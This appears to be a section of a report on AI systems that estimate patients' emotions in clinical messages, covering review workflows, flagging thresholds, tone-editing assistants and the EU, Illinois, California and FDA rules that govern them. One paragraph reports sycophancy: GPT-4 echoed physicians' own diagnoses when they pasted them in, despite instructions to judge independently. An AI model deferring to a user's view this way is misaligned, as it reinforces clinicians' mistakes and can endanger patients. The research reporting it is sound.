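A result from psychiatry is more worrying for emotional readings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly with people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Judging the risk of violence isn't the same as judging guilt or fear, but the two tasks are much more alike than judging emotions and choosing which food to remove from a meal.

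Judging first can also make clinicians hold on to a mistake. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made a diagnosis and then saw an AI system's suggestions. When their diagnosis was wrong, they corrected it 35% to 47% of the time, though the AI may also have been wrong in some of the cases they left uncorrected. They also sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong suggestion. The British oncologists often missed distress, so a nurse's first judgment may be wrong too, and a nurse who has just typed "coping well" may be reluctant to accept "fear: very likely".

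The order of review can also affect the AI's answer. When physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues pasted in their own answers with the case, GPT-4's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, even though its instructions were to analyse the case independently first. When it saw only the case, its analysis included all three of another physician's diagnoses in just 3%. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician and a model could reinforce each other's mistakes in this way. It suggests, as an idea to test, recording both opinions before either side sees the other's.

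Portal messages make it easy for the nurse to record a reading before seeing the system's. The system can save its reading of the patient's emotions when the message arrives, before the nurse opens it. For the chemotherapy message, the nurse would then see the patient's words and an empty box for the main worry, and would type "what to tell the sons" before the ratings appeared. If the system had rated fear and anxiety highest, the nurse could see the disagreement and reread the message. At ten seconds each, typing notes on 50 messages a day would take about eight minutes, which would be hard to justify for refill requests.

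### Reviewing selected cases

Selective review saves time by sending only some messages to a clinician. Usually the software gives each message a score, such as the probability of a crisis, and flags any message that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more serious cases but produces more false alarms, so somebody has to decide how many extra messages are worth reading to avoid missing one serious case.

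*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes Crisis Message Detector-1, a system in everyday use at a large American provider of online mental health care. It looks for signs of suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-harm and domestic violence in patients' messages to their clinicians. It first filters out messages that contain none of the phrases on a long list. A statistical model then estimates the probability that each remaining message indicates a crisis. If the estimate reaches 1%, the software posts the message to a team of crisis specialists. Such a low threshold makes sense because missing a suicidal patient is far worse than reading an unnecessary alert.

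In October 2022, the detector processed 102,471 messages, of which about one in 200 was a real crisis. The published rates imply about 780 alerts that month, or 25 a day, and two-thirds of them were real. The detector missed 17 crises out of roughly 530. Four of those never reached the statistical model because the list lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive". (Another count in the paper puts 28 crises among the messages that the list set aside, so the detector may have missed more.)

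The daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's assessment ranged from 8 to 13 minutes. Before the detector, responses took more than nine hours on average. A median isn't directly comparable with an average, but the drop is too large for that difference to explain. There was also no comparison group.

The same threshold worked very differently on an earlier test set of 481 messages, where the detector flagged 88% of the messages that weren't crises. The researchers had deliberately included messages from the week before a crisis, which are much harder to tell apart from crisis messages. A hospital therefore needs to test a threshold on its own ordinary messages rather than rely on someone else's results, or its staff may have to read nearly everything.

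In Swaminathan and colleagues' system, people still read every message that the detector didn't flag, so a miss meant a slower response. A hospital that reviews only flagged AI replies would lack this safeguard, and a missed reply would reach the patient without any clinician seeing it first.

A newer chatbot for people with depression in Hong Kong relies on keywords alone. According to *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, a phrase such as "suicidal" or "giving up" makes the chatbot stop its usual replies and show crisis hotlines. The research team reviews the chatbot's responses weekly, after users have read them. Keyword matching is simple and quick, but it would probably miss someone who prepares for suicide calmly and uses none of the listed phrases.

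Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 messages a week, the system misreads the patient's emotions in 100 of them, and each check takes 20 seconds. The table shows what different review thresholds might do. The numbers are invented.

| Messages flagged | Misreadings among them | Misreadings nobody checks | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 80 | 17 min |
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 67 min |
| 500 | 90 | 10 | 167 min |
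| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 333 min |

Reviewers may not correct a misreading even when the system flags it. If they correct a third of the misreadings they see, as the physicians did with the faulty drafts, they would correct 20 by checking the 200 flagged messages and 33 by checking all 1,000. Checking the other 800 messages would take nearly four and a half hours and add 13 corrections. Reviewers might also stay more alert with the smaller set, because 30% of its readings would be wrong, compared with 10% of the full set.

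All of this depends on the system flagging the right messages. RECAP can rate the wrong emotion "very likely", and a rule that flags only uncertain readings would miss that error. If a patient writes "I'm fine, thanks" two days after bad news, the system might confidently read the message as calm, and no clinician would check it. Vedadi and colleagues briefly describe a similar weakness in ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India. ASHABot sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply, but this helps only if the chatbot doesn't give a wrong answer instead.

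Some flags should therefore not depend on the AI's confidence. A hospital could send a clinician every message from a patient who has had a new cancer diagnosis or a bad scan in the past month, whatever emotions the AI reads in it. It could also have someone check a random 20 of the unflagged messages each week. If 2 of those 20 had been misread, the hospital could estimate that roughly a tenth of the unflagged readings were wrong, which it could not learn from the flagged ones.

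### Letting the clinician write and the AI adjust the tone

When the clinician writes first, the AI system only suggests warmer wording. *From Generation to Collaboration* tests this arrangement on 163 real portal exchanges with patients who had had prostate cancer surgery. The physicians' replies averaged 66 words. The researchers estimated that 91% of the patients' questions needed information from the patient's own record, which is a good reason to have someone with access to that record write the answer.

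In the paper's example, a patient asks about riding a bicycle again after surgery. The physician's answer is correct but curt. A reply written entirely by AI is kinder but gets medical details wrong, while an AI edit of the physician's answer keeps the advice and adds some sympathy.

The researchers measured changes to the medical content with two scores. Fact-recall is the share of medical facts in the physician's reply that remain after the edit. Fact-precision is the share of medical facts in the edited reply that the original supports. Suppose a nurse's reply to the chemotherapy patient contains four medical facts, and the edited version keeps all four but adds "most people feel better within a week". Recall is 4/4, or 1.0, and precision is 4/5, or 0.8.

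Edited replies came across as significantly more empathetic while preserving the facts better than replies written entirely by AI. A simple instruction to add empathy sometimes led to inaccuracies and speculation, so the team added stricter rules. AI models did the scoring, and people, including two urologists, checked how well it worked. The abstract reports no ratings from patients.

The two scores also give every fact equal weight. If the edit drops "call us today if you can't keep fluids down", recall falls from 1.0 to 0.75, the same as if it dropped the clinic's opening hours. A good average could therefore hide a few dangerous omissions.

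HAILEY, a writing assistant for online peer support, makes those changes easier to check. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) had it suggest individual sentences to insert or replace. If someone wrote "Don't worry!", HAILEY might suggest replacing it with "It must be a real struggle!" The writer saw each suggestion before it went in and could accept it with a click, rewrite it or ignore it.

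The non-clinical trial involved 300 volunteers from TalkLife, a website where people support one another with mental health problems. Few such volunteers have any training. After a short lesson on empathy, each participant wrote replies to ten real posts, with or without HAILEY's help. The researchers left out posts about suicide and self-harm and ran the trial outside the website, so the people who had written the posts didn't judge the replies.

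Replies written with HAILEY averaged 1.77 on an automatic score for expressed empathy from 0 to 6, compared with 1.48 for replies written without it. That is an increase of 19.6%, but only 0.29 points, and both averages are low. Other TalkLife users preferred the replies written with HAILEY 47% of the time, preferred those written without it 37% of the time, and rated the two equal the rest of the time.

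HAILEY most helped participants who said they found it hard to write supportive replies. Their average score was 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without, compared with 1.79 and 1.60 for the others, so with help they did almost as well as everyone else. About a fifth of those offered HAILEY's help never asked for it, and they scored lowest of all, at 1.13, though people who ignore such help may differ in other ways. In a hospital, too, the clinicians who write the most abrupt replies might be the ones who never ask for help.

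If the clinician writes the reply first, there may be no AI reading of the patient's emotions to correct. But this gives up most of the time that drafts are supposed to save, and it leaves the clinician to notice the emotion. If the nurse answers only the question about nausea, an AI edit could make that answer sound kind and still not mention the sons. After the nurse has written the reply, the system could use an emotional reading to point out that the patient also seemed worried about what to tell the sons.

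### Asking the patient

The system could also ask the patient whether it has read their emotions correctly. AMIE does something similar with medical facts. In the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues had it summarise its understanding and invite corrections before it discussed possible diagnoses. The guardrailed version does the same at the end of the interview. Neither system specifically asks the patient to confirm an emotional reading, so this is indirect evidence that the step is practical.

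Checking with the patient doesn't catch every error. A physician supervising the Boston chats had to correct AMIE after it told a patient that a past operation was still to come. Vedadi and colleagues also found invented or misremembered details in g-AMIE's notes, even though it had read a summary back to the actors. Some of those errors may have arisen when it wrote the note, after the actors had agreed to the summary. The patient should therefore confirm the same text that the clinician and the system go on to use.

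The few mental-health chatbots that let users correct how the chatbot labels their emotions are a closer precedent. They show that designers can build a correction step, but not that it makes the readings more accurate or the replies better.

The wording of a question to the patient would matter a great deal. "Our software rates your guilt as likely. Is this correct?" is unpleasant to read during chemotherapy and may suggest an idea the patient didn't have. An open question is safer: "You mentioned the nausea, your worry about whether this will get better, and your sons. Which would help most to talk about first?" It repeats only what the patient wrote and lets the patient choose what the reply should focus on, which RECAP's ratings don't cover.

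Patients may also agree with whatever the clinic suggests because disagreeing takes effort. A patient who tells a nurse "I'm fine" can as easily tell a program "Yes, that's right." Each question also gives a sick person another task and can add a day to a portal conversation. In live chat it adds only one more turn, so asking the patient may work better there than requiring a clinician's approval.

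Asking would make most sense when the other checks disagree, for instance if the nurse typed "what to tell the sons" and the system put fear first. The question shouldn't delay anything urgent, so the nurse should ask about the vomiting in the same message.

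## What do the laws require?

A hospital that wants to use software to estimate patients' feelings needs to know whether the law allows it, whether a clinician must review the result, and what the patient must be told. As of December 2026, the answers depend on where the patient lives, what kind of care they are getting, and whether the software analyzes their words or their voice and face. Some of the answers are open to interpretation.

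| Setting | May software estimate emotions? | Must a clinician review each reply? | Must the patient be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from written text | Yes | No | Only if the software replies on its own |
| EU, from voice or face | Yes for patients, mostly not for staff or students | No, but from December 2027 someone must be able to override it | Yes |
| Illinois, psychotherapy | No | Review doesn't lift the ban | In writing, with consent, if AI works from recorded or transcribed sessions |
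| California, clinical messages | The disclosure law sets no limit | No | Yes, unless a licensed provider has read the message |

### Words, voices and faces in the European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for emotion recognition systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines these as AI systems that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data, such as facial images, come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

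A patient's written words aren't biometric data, so RECAP's reading of the chemotherapy message would fall outside the definition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give a similar example of software that infers emotions from the text of an article. But under the guidelines, inferring emotions from the way someone types meets the definition. If the portal also recorded how long the patient hesitated over the line about the sons, and RECAP used that, the special rules would apply.

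The rules would certainly apply to EMVIS, which used video of patients' faces, and to software that checked a voicemail for a frightened tone. They probably wouldn't apply to software that transcribed the voicemail and used only the words. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, so the rules would cover a program that analyzed the chemotherapy patient's voice for fear, but not one that analyzed it for exhaustion.

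This distinction is odd, because a patient may find the label "guilt: likely" equally intrusive whatever data it came from. The Act's preamble justifies the rules partly by doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Those doubts also apply to text, since models and strangers often misjudge what a writer felt.

### Staff, students and the medical exception

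The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A hospital is a workplace, but the European Commission doesn't apply the ban to practitioners who use emotion recognition while examining a patient. It accepts that the software may also capture staff, and expects the hospital to take precautions against that.

The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work matters more when the software reads the clinician's emotions than when it reads the patient's. The Empathic-CDSS reads its user's face through a webcam, so it would probably be illegal in an EU hospital, where that user would be at work. The medical exception is unlikely to help, because the Commission limits therapeutic uses to medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. The Commission also says the exception doesn't cover general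 monitoring of stress, or even software meant to detect burnout or depression among staff.

The senior physicians who wanted EMVIS to film them too might be allowed to use it that way. In an example about call centres, the Commission allows emotion recognition for personal training, provided that the results don't reach human resources and can't affect the person's job.

The ban could apply to a university clinic because it covers education. Even if the medical exception covered treating students, the clinic couldn't use the data for any other purpose, so using EMVIS to spot students who lie to get sick leave would probably break the law.

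The ban doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission interprets it as covering only emotion inference from biometric data, to keep it consistent with the rest of the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A hospital that analysed the emotional tone of its nurses' written messages would therefore still be taking a risk.

### A duty to make oversight possible

The AI Act classifies any emotion recognition it does not ban as "high-risk", which brings extra duties. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page lists examples such as a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood and a call centre that analyses customers' voices, partly to decide when to pass an angry caller to a person. A hospital phone line that analysed callers' voices for distress would be much like the call centre.

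Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14 does not require a clinician to check each emotional reading before the patient receives a reply. It requires oversight that suits the system's risks, and separate confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people remotely. A hospital could perhaps comply by providing an override button, even if nobody ever used it. The article's requirement on awareness of automation bias is also modest. The physicians in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output, and ChatGPT's errors still misled them.

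Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the causes of automation bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it. For example, the vendor can design a clear screen, but only the hospital can decide how many messages a nurse must review in an hour.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including emotion recognition, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If a model of a system is lawfully on the market before its deadline, the vendor can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't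 change materially. This gives vendors a reason to launch a voice-reading tool before December 2027 and then avoid material changes to its design.

A system that uses only text could still be high-risk as a regulated product. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explain that this category covers AI that is itself such a product or a safety component of one. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July changes, a function that only assists users or makes a service more efficient is not a "safety component". This exclusion probably covers choosing a kinder opening sentence, but probably not flagging a suicidal patient.

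### What EU patients must be told

The EU's main duties to inform people have applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it by the time their exposure begins. The only exception is for law enforcement, so a hospital would have to tell patients about EMVIS even if a clinician checked its estimates. The duty doesn't cover emotion readings from text.

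People must also know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. The European Commission exempts AI output that a person acting as the patient's main contact has "properly reviewed and sent", but says companies shouldn't use the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure. A portal reply that the oncology nurse has read and sent would therefore be exempt, but AMIE's live chats in Boston, which a physician only watched, would not be if they took place in the EU.

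The chemotherapy patient might therefore never learn that software had drafted the reply and rated how guilty they felt. Data protection law still applies, and a hospital can tell patients more than the AI Act requires.

### Illinois bans emotion detection in therapy

Illinois's 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is much stricter. It bars licensed therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", make independent therapeutic decisions, or communicate therapeutically with clients. They may let AI generate treatment recommendations only with "review and approval by the licensed professional".

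Only the rule on recommendations includes those words about review. Legislators could have added them to the rule on emotional readings if they had wanted therapists to be able to approve such readings. The natural interpretation is that a therapist can't make an emotional reading lawful by checking or correcting it.

The Illinois ban covers text as well as voices and faces, but the Act doesn't define "detect". An ordinary language model that writes a sympathetic reply has, in some sense, already detected the client's emotion. RECAP detects emotion openly, which makes it easier to inspect and easier to penalise. Software that only highlighted the sentence about the sons might be legally safer, although a regulator could ask how it chose that sentence.

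Therapists may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling and billing, and for supplementary support, such as keeping records. Supplementary support can't involve therapeutic communication, which includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. A warm AI-drafted reply to a therapy client therefore seems to fall outside the permitted uses, even if the therapist rewrites it. But the exception for reviewed recommendations suggests that AI can do some therapeutic drafting, and it isn't clear how to reconcile the two rules.

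The ban may also rule out useful safety software. Crisis Message Detector-1 searches patients' messages for suicidal thoughts, which are arguably mental states, and the Act has no exception for emergencies. Taken literally, the Act would stop therapists from using the detector at all. Peer support is exempt, so volunteers with little training could probably still use a writing assistant like HAILEY when a psychologist could not.

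Physicians aren't on the Act's list of licensed professionals, so a psychiatrist may be free to use a reading that a psychologist must not. (The Act also reserves therapy for licensed professionals, which would literally stop psychiatrists from providing it. The legislature can hardly have meant that.)

Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000, and Illinois's professional regulator, IDFPR (2025), investigates suspected violations. The law firm HeplerBroom advises that the Act covers anyone who treats Illinois residents, wherever the provider is based. An online service with clients in many states would need to check the rules in each one.

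### The same system in two inboxes

Suppose an Illinois hospital installs RECAP for all its portal messages. The chemotherapy patient writes to the oncology nurse, who raises the system's rating for guilt, lowers its rating for anxiety, reads the new draft and sends it. The Act probably doesn't apply, even if the reply is comforting, because the nurse is helping with the effects of cancer treatment and isn't providing psychotherapy.

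The patient also sees a clinical psychologist about their fear of the cancer, and sends the psychologist the same message. RECAP produces the same seven ratings. The psychologist may be the best person at the hospital to correct the ratings, but would break the law just by letting RECAP produce them.

If RECAP reads every message on arrival, it estimates the patient's emotions before anyone decides who should answer. To comply, the hospital would have to sort messages by recipient first and turn off emotion readings for the psychologist's inbox.

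AI could still schedule the psychologist's appointments and help with therapy notes. If it worked from recorded or transcribed sessions, the hospital would have to explain the AI's purpose in writing and get the patient's consent. Accepting general terms of use wouldn't count as consent.

The Act is harder to apply to a social worker in the cancer clinic. Licensed social workers are on its list, and an oncologist might well ask one to help the patient talk to their sons. That help could be practical advice or therapy, depending on how the conversation goes. The cautious choice would be to switch off the readings for the social worker too, which would leave RECAP running mainly in the inboxes where emotions matter less.

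The EU's emotion recognition rules would not apply to RECAP in either inbox, because it uses only text. The rules would apply if the psychologist met the patient by video and software analysed the patient's face.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's law requires telling patients about the use of AI but doesn't restrict AI systems' readings of patients' emotions. Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI for messages about a patient's clinical information must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. Phone calls must include the disclaimer at the start and end, according to Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75*. In August, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed the requirement as existing law.

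California's disclaimer requirement doesn't apply if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. JD Supra's *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI* explains that the review must happen before the message is sent. A hospital where a nurse checks every draft therefore doesn't have to mention AI. UC San Diego Health does more than this law requires by telling patients that a named clinician reviewed an automated draft. Other hospitals may prefer not to mention AI, since patients tend to be slightly less satisfied with a reply when they know AI wrote it.

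For the exemption to apply, the provider has to read the message itself. If a nurse approved only RECAP's ratings and let the system send the reply, the hospital would have to include the disclaimer. After an override, the nurse would have to read the new draft. But the exemption doesn't depend on how well the nurse reads it. The physicians who missed the signs of a blood clot in a simulated draft had still read and reviewed it.

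A reading that stays on the nurse's screen isn't a message to the patient, so AB 3030 doesn't require anyone to disclose it.

### Software for clinicians and software for patients

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's current guidance on that exclusion. To qualify for the exclusion, software must, among other conditions, support or make recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

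A vendor can help meet the second condition by explaining the software. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that the FDA recommends stating the software's intended use, the patients it is for and the information it needs, and describing plainly how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates, according to the National Law Review. A portal message that can wait until the afternoon should therefore raise fewer problems than a live chat in which the clinician has 20 seconds to review the AI's reading.

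RECAP seems well suited to independent review because the nurse can compare the ratings with the patient's own words and the model's summary. But if the model doesn't use the ratings to write the draft, the screen doesn't show what the draft is based on. It is also doubtful whether "guilt: likely" is a medical recommendation when its only purpose is to set the tone of a reply, though "probable depression" would be much closer to a diagnosis.

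This exclusion covers only recommendations to professionals, so software that speaks directly to patients can't use it. The distinction makes sense because a clinician can compare the advice with their training and the patient's record, and most patients can't. A chatbot that falls outside the exclusion is still a medical device only if it meets the legal definition of one. The 2026 guidance offers chatbot developers little help, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists patient-facing software among the subjects the guidance leaves out.

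Review before contact falls between software for professionals and software for patients. RECAP would show its ratings to the nurse, but it writes the draft for the patient. If nurses sent nearly every draft unchanged, the FDA might reasonably question whether the software was advising a professional. Like Article 14, the exclusion depends on the software making review possible, but doesn't itself require the nurse to review anything.

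### Who answers for a message that a clinician approved?

Suppose the nurse approves the draft that describes vomiting as normal, and the patient waits for the next infusion and becomes dangerously dehydrated. In the United States, who owes the patient compensation depends mainly on state malpractice law, since none of the laws above settles it. The test is broadly whether the clinician took reasonable care. The nurse adopted the advice by sending it, so pointing out that the software wrote it is unlikely to be much of a defence.

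The hospital would usually be liable for its employee's negligence as well, and might be at fault itself if it left too little time for review. The patient could also try to sue the vendor, which would probably argue that the nurse could have stopped the message.

Therapists in Illinois who use AI to assist them must keep "full responsibility" for everything it produces. In California, two medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who violate AB 3030, while clinics are subject to enforcement under the state's health code. The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the vendor and the hospital. The European Commission doesn't treat employees who follow their organisation's instructions as separately responsible users of a system, but a nurse could still face a negligence claim or professional discipline under national law.

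Supporters of this arrangement want a professional to stay responsible, because a nurse can explain a mistake to the patient and can lose a licence over it. This responsibility gives the nurse a strong reason to read carefully and the standing to refuse a bad draft. The doctor in the Parkinson's workshops who said nobody would blame the CT machine took much the same view. Kyle Hillman of the state's social workers' association praised the Illinois law in IDFPR's announcement for strengthening oversight "while allowing for thoughtful innovation".

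Critics object that the reviewer may take the blame for things they hardly control. The nurse didn't choose the model, can't tell why it rated fear above guilt, and may have 50 messages to answer before going home. Clinicians reviewing other kinds of AI output have often missed planted errors, which suggests the task itself is part of the problem. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. A hospital that thinks this way has less reason to fix a poor system, because it can blame the nurse for any mistake.

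The critics' case is stronger for emotional readings than for medical advice. An oncology nurse should know that vomiting during chemotherapy can be urgent, and the dangerous sentence was on the nurse's screen. It would be much less fair to blame the nurse for accepting "guilt: unlikely", which nobody could check without asking the patient, or for making an override that had no effect on the model's reply. It would be fairer to hold the vendor responsible for whether the ratings change the reply, and the hospital for how much time its reviewers get.

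The hospital could work out what went wrong only if it kept the original reading, the override, both drafts and a log of how long the nurse spent on them. Those records could clear the nurse or suggest a careless review, for example if the nurse approved the final draft in four seconds.
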